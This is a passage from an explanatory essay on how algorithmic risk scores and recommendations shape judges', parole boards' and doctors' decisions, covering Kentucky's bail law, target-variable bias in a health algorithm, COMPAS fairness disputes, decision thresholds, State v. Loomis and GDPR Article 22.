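Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty, like youth, can make a person seem both less blameworthy and more likely to reoffend. Judges who saw no score may have treated the labourer's hard life as a partial excuse, while those who saw one may have treated it as a sign of higher risk. If so, the score changed which purpose of sentencing the judges had in mind.

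But the judges may instead have made different predictions. Skeem and colleagues also suggest that stereotypes could have led judges to read the same score as a higher risk for the poorer man. Green and Chen point out that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it compared the judges' sentences but not their estimates of risk. Skeem and colleagues chose a borderline case, where irrelevant facts are most likely to matter, and they expect weaker effects in real courtrooms, where judges know more about the defendant.

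### Adding a recommendation without changing the score

A recommendation could affect decisions even if the score does not. Courts often introduce both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate, but Kentucky introduced them at different times. Albright studied about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the state used a single checklist to score defendants from 0 to 24. Pretrial officers told judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), and the judges decided on bail within a few minutes.

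In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the scores. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The recommendation of no money bail for low- and moderate-risk cases was far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had previously set no money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature put the cutoff at 14, giving liberty more weight relative to missed court dates and new arrests than judges had.

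After the law took effect, the share of decisions without money bail rose about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants just below the cutoff of 14 with those just above it. Those just below were 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely afterwards, an increase of 6.2 points.

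The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to new information about risk. To check, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised the rate of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), a Minneapolis Fed article, reports a 50% increase for defendants just below the cutoff, but that figure comes from an earlier draft of Albright's paper.

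The recommendation affected decisions even when the defendant was obviously low-risk. Among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for some mistakes. A judge has a personal reason to be strict, because everyone can see her mistake if she releases a man who then commits a robbery, but no one can prove she was wrong to jail a man who would have stayed out of trouble. When the law recommends release, she can say that she followed it, and the legislature takes some of the blame.

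The Kentucky data are consistent with the explanation that judges follow the recommendation to protect themselves, but don't establish it. A judge might instead follow the recommendation because she thinks elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how much liberty matters.

Angelova and colleagues found that judges followed recommendations to detain more often for a brief period before elections. This is stronger evidence of self-protection, because the judges' views on liberty and safety are unlikely to have changed and changed back within months.

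McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a similar idea into the threshold formula. They assume that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it by ignoring a recommendation. One reason could be fear of an audit or a public backlash. Another could be that people tend to feel losses more sharply than gains, and may treat the recommended action as the baseline for measuring losses.

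Suppose a judge thinks that releasing someone who then commits a crime is four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. The second row of the table follows McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which being blamed for ignoring advice adds 5 to the weight of a bad release. The third row follows Albright's explanation, in which being able to share the blame subtracts 2.

| Situation | Cost to the judge of a needless jailing | Cost to the judge of a release that ends in a crime | Threshold for jail |
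|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The tool recommends jail | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| The tool recommends release | 1 | 2 | 33% |

When this judge concludes from all the evidence that a man's risk is 15%, she will release him if there is no recommendation but jail him if the tool recommends it. In the second case, she doesn't act on information that she believes and the tool lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the resulting loss can be large enough to make any recommendation worse than none.

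Their result assumes that, without advice, the judge would weigh the errors as the public wants. If she gives bad releases too much weight because she fears the headlines, a recommendation to release could move her closer to the right threshold. Suppose the public considers a bad release only twice as bad as a needless jailing. The judge in the table would then be too strict without a recommendation, and sharing the blame would move her exactly to the public's threshold.

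### Why the effects in real courts look small

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. In the Dane County trial, showing the judge the Public Safety Assessment barely changed how many people the judge released. If judges mostly disregard a tool, it can't be distorting their values much.

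Kentucky's law requiring risk assessment changed bail decisions more than it changed who was in jail. A report published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after the law took effect. They would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. One likely reason the increase was small is that many defendants had already been getting out by paying bail, so removing the payment didn't change whether they were released. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson's separate study of the law, found that the law's effects faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

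Risk information can greatly change who goes to jail even when its average effect is small. In the experiment by Skeem and colleagues, it raised the poorer defendant's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the richer defendant's by about the same amount. The average across the two stayed at about 53%, so a study that measured only the overall incarceration rate would have found no effect.

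The fading of the law's effect in Kentucky also doesn't show whether the law had changed judges' values or their incentives. Judges may have stopped paying attention to the recommendation, or they may have found that it protected them less from blame than they expected.

### Should a tool show a probability or a recommendation?

A risk score could change people's decisions by changing their values or their incentives. Green and Chen's participants had no reputation to protect, so fear of blame can't explain their decisions. If they did weigh the considerations differently, it was probably because the score drew their attention to risk and nothing comparable drew it to liberty or poverty. They saw no recommendation, so removing recommendations wouldn't solve that problem. A court could show judges an estimate of the harm of jail alongside the risk score, or ask them to set a risk threshold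 before they see the score. Green and Chen say it is still unknown whether presenting the score differently would prevent the shift.

If the problem is blame, it matters more which action the tool recommends. A recommendation to jail someone strengthens a judge's existing incentive to be strict, while a recommendation to release weakens it. A state could therefore recommend release for safer defendants and make no recommendation for the rest, as Kentucky did. Bernalillo County moved in that direction when it removed the word "Detain" from its matrix. McLaughlin and Spiess's model similarly implies that, under certain conditions, a tool should make one kind of recommendation less often if people are reluctant to override it.

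If a judge follows a recommendation to avoid being blamed, she is applying the legislature's values instead of her own. The legislature may want that, but a court can't then cite her approval as evidence that she weighed the case independently.

Showing only a probability still puts pressure on people, because they may read a high score as a recommendation to act. Albright quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of ignoring a high-risk rating: "you're just going to let them go?" McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a tool could withhold its score in borderline cases, where the score is least informative and the person's own knowledge is most useful. This discards some information but lets the person decide without the pressure of a score.

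McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested a related idea in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. Participants made 25 hiring decisions about hypothetical applicants, with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than unaided participants, and better decisions than any algorithm made alone. This shows that well-designed advice can help people combine information. Because the experiment had a fixed definition of a good hire, it doesn't show whether such advice would leave people's values unchanged when they disagree about what counts as a good result.

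## Is the prediction itself free of value judgments?

A court that shows its judges a probability and no recommendation may hope to leave the value judgments to them. That works only if the people who produced the probability made no value judgments of their own. Philosophers have disputed since the 1950s whether scientists can avoid making value judgments in their work, and much of what they said applies to people who build risk tools.

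### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't do their job without judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on what would happen if she were wrong. She should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

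In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the whole batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, its verdict may be wrong for one of them, but if it reports the probability that the batch is safe, each can decide whether that probability is high enough.

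Jeffrey's argument favours giving courts probabilities instead of labels. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. A clerk should text him a reminder, because a text costs almost nothing, but a judge might want a much higher probability before jailing him. Both can use the 20% figure, whereas the label "low risk" could mislead the clerk and "high risk" could mislead the judge.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, so she has still decided that her evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

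In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas sides with Rudner and argues that value judgments enter even when scientists record their data. In a 1978 study, researchers exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how common liver cancer was. Counting doubtful slides as cancer raises the risk of needless regulation, while counting them as healthy raises the risk that people will be exposed to a dangerous chemical. Douglas concludes that scientists have to consider which mistake is worse.

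Douglas argues that scientists can't avoid value judgments by reporting how uncertain they are about each slide, because they often can't estimate this uncertainty well and would have to judge whether the estimate itself was good enough.

Court staff face similar choices when they compile the records used to train a risk tool. A clerk may have to decide whether to record a failure to appear for a man who arrived three hours late, or for one who was in hospital. If clerks count both as failures, the tool will learn to predict lateness and illness as well as flight.

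A court can partly answer Rudner's argument by checking whether the score is calibrated. If it is, its probabilities match the recorded rates, whatever its builders valued. But this check uses the same kind of records that trained the tool, so it can't show whether the clerks who kept those records counted the right things.

### What should the tool predict?

Builders also must choose a *target variable*, the recorded outcome that the algorithm learns to predict. This choice can involve a value judgment even if the resulting probabilities are perfectly accurate.

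Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show only whom the police arrested. Suppose 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, and the police arrest half the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. A calibrated prediction of arrest would average 10% in the more heavily policed neighbourhood and 5% in the other, although their residents are equally likely to offend. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that over-policing probably biases arrest data against Black people in this way.

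In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) suggest that builders could use data on convictions instead of arrests, or on serious offences, where police may have less discretion. But serious offences are rarer, so the algorithm would have fewer cases to learn from. Builders would have to decide how much precision to give up for a fairer measure.

A health care algorithm shows how much the choice of what to predict can matter. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that hospitals used to find patients for a program offering extra nursing and appointments. The tool predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015.

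The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but it did not predict illness equally well. At the score that qualified patients for the program automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This happened because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on each Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination could all contribute to this difference in spending.

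They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm rated riskiest.

| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
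|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that mainly wants to save money has a reason to predict costs, while one that wants to help the sickest patients has a reason to predict illness. Choosing between these aims is a value judgment, but the people building the algorithm may never consider it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that hospitals collect much of their data for billing, which makes cost an easy prediction target.

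The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. If the doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, the share would have been 26.9%. So a hospital can't assume that doctors will make up for a badly chosen target.

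### Who counts as high risk?

Someone has to choose the cutoff that turns a probability into a label such as "high risk". Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the builders of criminal justice tools sometimes set the thresholds for recommendations themselves, sometimes leave them to a government agency, and sometimes share the task with one.

A cutoff that suits one place may not suit another. According to Wang and colleagues, in some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool. If a court there adopts a cutoff based on the original data, it will detain people whose risk is much lower than the label suggests.

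The choice of cutoff also affects the error rates for different groups. Stephanie Wykstra's article *What is “Fair”?* (2018) describes a dispute about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants not rearrested within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received high risk scores, compared with 24% of White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded that Black and White defendants in the same risk category were equally likely to be rearrested.

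Both findings can be true. If one group has a higher rearrest rate, no imperfect tool can give scores the same meaning for both groups and also produce equal error rates. Better statistics can measure this conflict, but someone still has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Wykstra quotes the statistician Richard Berk and co-authors, who argue that this decision belongs to "stakeholders", not to statisticians or computer scientists.

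### Error costs built into training

Some algorithms assign people directly to a category, so the builder has to set how much each kind of error counts during training. Suppose 1% of people on probation will commit a homicide. An algorithm that minimises the number of mistakes might predict that nobody will, and be right 99% of the time. To get useful warnings, the builder has to make a missed killer count for more than a false alarm. If it counts ten times as much, the algorithm should flag everyone whose risk is above 1/11, or about 9%.

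Philadelphia's probation department faced this choice with a tool for predicting homicide. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, the department judged that a killing was worse than giving someone more supervision than they needed, so it accepted more false positives than false negatives. Police in Durham, England, made a similar choice in HART, a tool that sorts arrested people by their risk of reoffending. They treated underestimating a person's risk as worse than overestimating it.

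A cost ratio that makes sense for one decision can be badly wrong for another. Flagging people with a 9% risk may be reasonable if a false alarm only means more meetings with a probation officer. But a court that used the same flag to jail people would be treating months in jail as no worse than those extra meetings.

Pennsylvania's parole board has used forecasts that give a category instead of a probability. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) reports that board members saw one of three predictions for each prisoner: no arrest, an arrest for a non-violent crime, or an arrest for a violent crime. They also saw a "reliability" rating of low, medium or high, which measured how consistently the algorithm made the same forecast for that prisoner, not how likely the forecast was to be correct.

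These categories can be misleading. In test data, about 27% of the prisoners the algorithm classed as "no arrest" were arrested within two years. That was far lower than the 58% among people the board had released, but a board member could easily take "no arrest" to mean a risk much lower than 27%.

The forecasts seem to have influenced the board. Some arrived too late for it to use, which let Berk compare decisions made with and without them. Among prisoners whose current conviction was not for a violent crime but who had a high-reliability forecast of a violent arrest, the board paroled 54% when it didn't have the forecast and 39% when it did. The comparison wasn't fully random, since prisoners convicted of violent crimes had priority for forecasts, but Berk analysed those prisoners separately.

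A board that doesn't know how a tool weighs different errors could count the same value judgment twice. Suppose the builder of a similar tool treats a missed violent crime as ten times as bad as a false alarm. A board member who sees the prediction "violent arrest" may assume that such an arrest is more likely than not, when the prisoner's risk might be only 10%. If she then refuses parole because she too considers a missed violent crime much worse, she adds her own caution to the builder's.

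This problem can remain even when the algorithm gives a number. If missed crimes count ten times as much in training and the builder doesn't correct for this afterwards, the algorithm's estimate of the odds of a crime will be ten times too high. A true risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) then becomes a predicted risk of about 53% (odds of 10 to 9). Jeffrey's division of labour requires a probability without this distortion.

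### Predicting harm or predicting benefit

Most risk tools predict who is likely to have a bad outcome, not who would benefit most from an intervention. Suppose supervision would reduce one man's chance of missing court from 60% to 55%, and another's from 30% to 15%. A court that supervises the riskiest people will choose the first man, although supervising the second would do three times as much to prevent missed court dates.

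Ludwig and Mullainathan say that vendors often make the mistake of predicting the risk of crime when they should predict the benefit of a social program for people in the criminal justice system. Liu and colleagues give an example from unemployment insurance, where a tool assigned people to compulsory job services based on its prediction of how long they would claim benefits. A study of the program found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

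Liu and colleagues accept, however, that there can be moral reasons to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more. Benefits are also harder to estimate than risks, because no one can observe what happens to the same person both with and without the intervention. A builder might therefore choose to predict risk for practical reasons, but should tell users, who may otherwise assume that the people with the highest scores are the ones they can help most.

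### A flawed approach or poor construction?

Wang and colleagues think the problems go deeper than individual design choices. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them. Officials who write rules by hand can deliberate about several goals, whereas such an algorithm maximises accuracy in predicting one outcome. The approach therefore moves political choices into the design of the tool, while seeming to remove them from policy.

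Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples of predictive optimization, and examined eight in detail, including a hiring tool, a tool that predicts child maltreatment, and COMPAS. Their seven objections included low accuracy, the difficulty of contesting a decision, and prediction targets that don't match the decision maker's goals. They found concrete or partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such tools are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a tool before anyone uses it, instead of critics having to prove that it does harm.

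The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. For more than half of the 56 combinations of tool and objection, it was only partial or circumstantial, sometimes because the companies had disclosed so little. These gaps are a good reason to demand more information from developers, but they don't show that every tool fails. Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and human judgment has serious flaws too.

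Ludwig and Mullainathan had earlier blamed "shoddy construction" for many of the same failures. They argue that builders ignore goals that matter to decision-makers, test their tools on incomplete data and pay too little attention to how people will use them. Regulators let this happen, since no one has to prove that an algorithm works, whereas a drug company must prove that a new medicine does. On this view, better design and regulation could fix most of the problems.

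Their main example is a pretrial tool that New York City introduced in 2019, which they helped build. The city set the threshold by estimating how many more people judges could release without increasing the rate of missed court dates. The old tool had recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants, and the new one recommended it for about 84% of both groups. Judges' decisions still favoured White defendants by 3 percentage points.

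New York shows that a city can choose its threshold openly and greatly reduce a racial gap in recommendations. But it was an unusually easy case, because state law specified missing court as the outcome that mattered, and courts record that directly. An employer has no comparable record of who is a good employee. Sales figures leave out how someone treats colleagues, and managers' ratings may be biased. Building better algorithms therefore seems a more convincing answer to Wang and colleagues for bail than for hiring.

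The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since both want stricter scrutiny before a tool is used. *Against Predictive Optimization* shares all four of its authors with the paper by Liu and colleagues, which sets out ways to design and test tools around the effects of decisions.

### Which choices can be left to the decision-maker?

A builder can leave the decision threshold to the user by providing calibrated probabilities. The user can also decide how much different outcomes matter if the tool predicts them separately. A judge who sees separate probabilities of a missed court date and a violent arrest can give the violent arrest more weight, but she can't if she sees only the probability that one or the other will happen.

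The builder has to decide which outcomes to predict, over what period, and what counts as an instance of each. A judge can't turn a prediction of arrest into a prediction of crime, and a doctor can't work out a patient's needs from predicted costs alone. A builder could offer several versions, such as one for costs and another for illness, but would still have to choose which versions to offer. If a tool gives only categories, the builder also has to define them by choosing cutoffs or deciding how heavily to weigh each kind of error.

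Builders should disclose these choices in terms that users can act on. For a category, they should state how often people in it have the outcome and any relative weight that training gave to false positives and false negatives. For a target variable, they should state what the data recorded. A doctor who knows that a score predicts spending can look for sick patients on whom the health system has spent little. She would have no reason to do so if she thought the score measured need.

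## Whose trade-offs should a decision use, and must they be the same for everyone?

Even if a tool reports only a calibrated probability, someone has to set the decision threshold, and people facing the same decision set very different ones. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (Monahan and Silver, 2003), 26 judges indicated how likely someone must be to commit violence before they would order a short stay in a psychiatric hospital. They chose from five risk classes taken from an earlier study of patients. Their answers varied greatly, but as a group they chose the middle one, in which the chance of violence was 26%.

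A threshold of 26% implies, by the cost formula, that failing to commit a violent person is 2.8 times as bad as committing a harmless one. But the survey measured thresholds only roughly. The next class down had a risk of 8%, so a judge who picked 26% might also have committed someone with a 15% risk if the survey had offered that option. Her threshold could be anywhere between 8% and 26%, and her cost ratio anywhere from 2.8 to about 11.

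### Jurors who call a 1% risk "likely"

About 20 American states and the federal government let courts confine some sex offenders indefinitely after their prison sentences end, typically if they are "likely" to commit another sex crime. For *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?* (2014), Knighton, Murrie and colleagues surveyed 153 jurors in Texas who had just decided such cases. The researchers asked whether an offender with a 1% chance of committing a new sex crime was "likely" to do so, then repeated the question for higher percentages.

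The last column of the table shows the cost ratio implied by acting at each level of risk.

| Risk | Who would call it "likely", or act on it | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% of jurors | At least 99 |
| 15% | 82% of jurors | At least 5.7 |
| 25% | 97% of jurors | At least 3 |
| 26% | Monahan and Silver's judges, as a group | At least 2.8 |
| 50% | All jurors | At least 1 |

A juror who would confine a man because he has a 1% risk of committing another sex crime treats one such crime as at least 99 times as bad as indefinitely confining someone who would not have committed one. That threshold would also justify confining nearly every sex offender. In one study, 3.2% of sex offenders released from Texas prisons were charged with a new sexual offence within about five years, so even the average risk was above 1%.

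These answers probably don't measure the jurors' values. The percentages always appeared in ascending order, and Knighton and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged people to say yes to the low ones. Some jurors may also have had trouble with percentages, or have used "likely" to mean that the crime would be terrible if it happened.

The jurors may also have set their thresholds to match their verdicts. All 14 trials ended in commitment. Among jurors who had heard that the offender's score on a standard risk tool was in one of the two lower categories, 74% called a 1% risk "likely", compared with 31% of those who had heard a high score. A juror who has just voted to confine a fairly low-risk man has a reason to say that a low risk is enough. The trials also differed in other ways, and the men with low scores may have committed more disturbing crimes. But if jurors chose the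 verdict first, the cost ratio only describes their decisions and doesn't explain them.

### Letting the person affected decide

In medicine, the patient has the best claim to set the threshold because she suffers from either error. But a patient's values can't settle some medical decisions, such as who gets a scarce donor organ or whether someone with a dangerous infection has to isolate.

When the two errors harm different people, none of those people can fairly set the threshold for all of them. A man facing commitment would probably want a threshold close to 100%, while a neighbour he has threatened might want one close to zero. The same conflict arises in hiring, between the applicant and the firm.

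One response is to ask people to imagine being in both positions. Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, asked whether people would rather spend three days in a psychiatric hospital or be attacked by someone with a knife. Most chose the hospital, but a substantial minority chose the attack. If three days in hospital are worse than the attack, no probability of an attack can justify commitment, because everyone who is committed bears the harm of the stay.

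This method gives the two sides' interests equal weight, but it doesn't produce agreement. The survey comparing jail with crime found a similarly wide spread of answers. Mossman and Hart conclude that their respondents implicitly favoured strict criteria for commitment, which would release a large share of potentially violent people. The Texas jurors' answers suggest the opposite preference. The two studies concern different crimes and very different lengths of confinement, but the jurors also had no reason to imagine being confined themselves.

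A defendant's preferences can still matter when someone else sets the risk threshold. Suppose a court finds that a night-time curfew and daily phone calls would reduce a defendant's risk by the same amount. One defendant might work nights and lose his job under the curfew, while another might find the calls humiliating. Letting each choose would not increase the risk to potential victims.

### One threshold for everyone

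A legislature can set a threshold on behalf of both the people who might be confined and the people they might harm. Voters can see the rule and try to change it, and two people with the same risk get the same decision.

Some American states have come close to doing this for sex offenders. Knighton and colleagues report that Iowa's law defines "likely" as more likely than not, and that courts in Florida and Washington interpret the word the same way. Other states require the crime to be "highly likely" or "substantially probable" without giving a number. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to attach a percentage to "likely", reasoning that the word requires "contextual, not statistical, analysis". North Dakota's supreme court chose a definition that it said "prevents a contest over percentage points". Texas had no definition, so the jurors in the survey had to supply their own.

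A threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. If courts relied only on the risk tool, this threshold would rule out most of the confinements in the Texas survey, where the men's scores corresponded to estimated risks of between 5% and 52%, depending on the score and the period covered. Iowa's lawmakers may have intended courts to use other evidence as well, or they may have borrowed the phrase "more likely than not" from the usual standard of proof in civil cases without considering how it weighs the two errors. Either way, anyone who thinks the threshold is too high or too low can identify the words to change, whereas in Massachusetts they would have to work out the threshold from a series of verdicts.

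The best-known argument for uniformity is in *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical. If one judge would jail a man and another would release him, his freedom depends on which of them he is assigned by chance.

This objection applies even if both New Mexico judges have reasonable values. Each could explain why a 40% risk does or does not justify jail, but the defendant would get the strict judge only because she was working that day.

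Kahneman and co-authors divide noise into three parts. Level noise is variation in how strict judges are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how judges react to particular kinds of case, such as when one is harsh on shoplifters and another on drunk drivers. Occasion noise is variation in the same judge's decisions from day to day. A uniform threshold mainly addresses level noise. If judges also disagree about whether being young or having children should raise a defendant's threshold, the rule has to specify whether they do.

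A threshold can be wrong even if it is applied to everyone. A state that adopted the 1% threshold would treat sex offenders alike, but it would confine nearly all of them. Variation among judges also helps researchers, who can learn by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

### When discretion does better than a rule

The main objection to a uniform rule is that it ignores relevant differences between people. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) to strike down a law that made the death penalty automatic for first-degree murder. The Court held that a jury must be able to consider the defendant's character and the circumstances of the crime.

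Whether discretion improves decisions depends partly on how much officials differ. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30% risk, 20 of them are sole carers of small children, and the public, after careful thought, would set the threshold for jail at 25% for most people and 40% for sole carers. A court that followed the public's values would jail 80 people and release the 20 carers.

The table compares four policies. In the two rows with discretion, every judge adds 15 points to the threshold for sole carers, as the public would, but half the judges are stricter than the public and half are more lenient.

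| Policy | Others jailed (of 80) | Sole carers jailed (of 20) | Decisions the public would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 25% | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Discretion, thresholds 3 points too low or too high | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion, thresholds 15 points too low or too high | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A rule with separate thresholds of 25% and 40% | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Discretion is better than a single threshold when the judges' thresholds are close together, because the judges take the children into account, but worse when the thresholds are far apart, because strict judges jail everyone and lenient judges release everyone. Monahan and Silver's judges varied greatly, which suggests that real differences can be large. The example also favors discretion by assuming that judges respond to the children and to nothing irrelevant. Virginia judges' sentences, for instance, varied with race as well as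 youth.

The approach in the last row does as well as the best judges without depending on who hears the case. But it requires lawmakers to have thought of sole carers in advance, and they can't foresee everything. For example, a defendant might be due to donate a kidney to his sister next week. A judge needs some freedom to respond to facts like that.

Individual justice therefore supports varying the threshold by defendant but not by judge. If a planned kidney donation is a reason to release one man, it should also count for another man in the same position, whichever judge he sees. A judge who departs from the rule should be able to justify the departure with a fact about the case, rather than with the judge's own greater strictness.

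If reasonable people will never agree on how bad jail is compared with crime, that seems a better reason to settle the threshold by a vote than to let it depend on which official is on duty. Disagreement is a stronger reason to let thresholds differ between places. A county that writes its own matrix for the Public Safety Assessment can adopt a lower threshold because its residents want one, and they can vote out the officials who chose it. However, people who pose the same risk can then get different decisions in neighboring counties.

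The arguments seem to favour letting patients set their own thresholds and having a public body set a default for bail and commitment that states some exceptions and leaves room for unforeseen ones. The answer for hiring is less clear. A firm may legitimately value things its competitors don't, so two firms need not use the same threshold. But two managers filling the same job at one firm have no more reason to differ than two judges in the same court.

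### *Loomis*: a score may inform a sentence but not determine it

The law mostly addresses how much a human must contribute to a decision, and much less which trade-offs that human should apply. The leading American case concerns Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors linked to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. In 2013 he was convicted of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

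In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process for three reasons. He couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret, the score described groups of people rather than him, and it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence, but restricted how judges may use the tool.

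A Wisconsin judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave two reasons, one about prediction and one about values, for wanting a human to do more than apply the COMPAS score. The state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't capture, and the court expects judges to use similar discretion. The court also called COMPAS "a poor fit" for setting a sentence's length, because the tool measures treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also serves purposes such as retribution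 and deterrence.

It is hard to say exactly when a score is determinative. Suppose a judge refuses probation to anyone whose risk is above 30%. She reads a man's record and estimates his risk at 25%, then sees a high score and raises her estimate to 35%. The score has changed the outcome, even though most of her estimate came from the record. If the record alone had led her to estimate 35%, the high score would not have changed the outcome. Read strictly, the rule against determinative scores allows her to consider a score only when it doesn't change her decision.

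The court can't have meant that, because it also approved of using COMPAS to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. A score can't help anyone avoid prison without changing some decisions. On a looser reading, the score may change the decision if the judge has also weighed other factors and can state them. But then a judge could comply by listing the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, which are available in almost every case. Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

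The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin doubted that the limits would change much. He pointed out in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

The ruling also requires any report that includes a COMPAS score to warn the judge about the tool's secret formula, its reliance on group data, possible racial disparities, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, and the fact that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. These warnings may help a judge decide how far to trust the prediction, but they don't address how much risk justifies prison. Two Wisconsin judges could therefore follow *Loomis* scrupulously and apply very different thresholds. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017, which left the ruling binding in Wisconsin but not in other states.

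### SCHUFA: a score can itself be the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person still has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

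A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every recommendation the algorithm produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weights secret. It said it had made no decision about her, because the banks decide whom to lend to.

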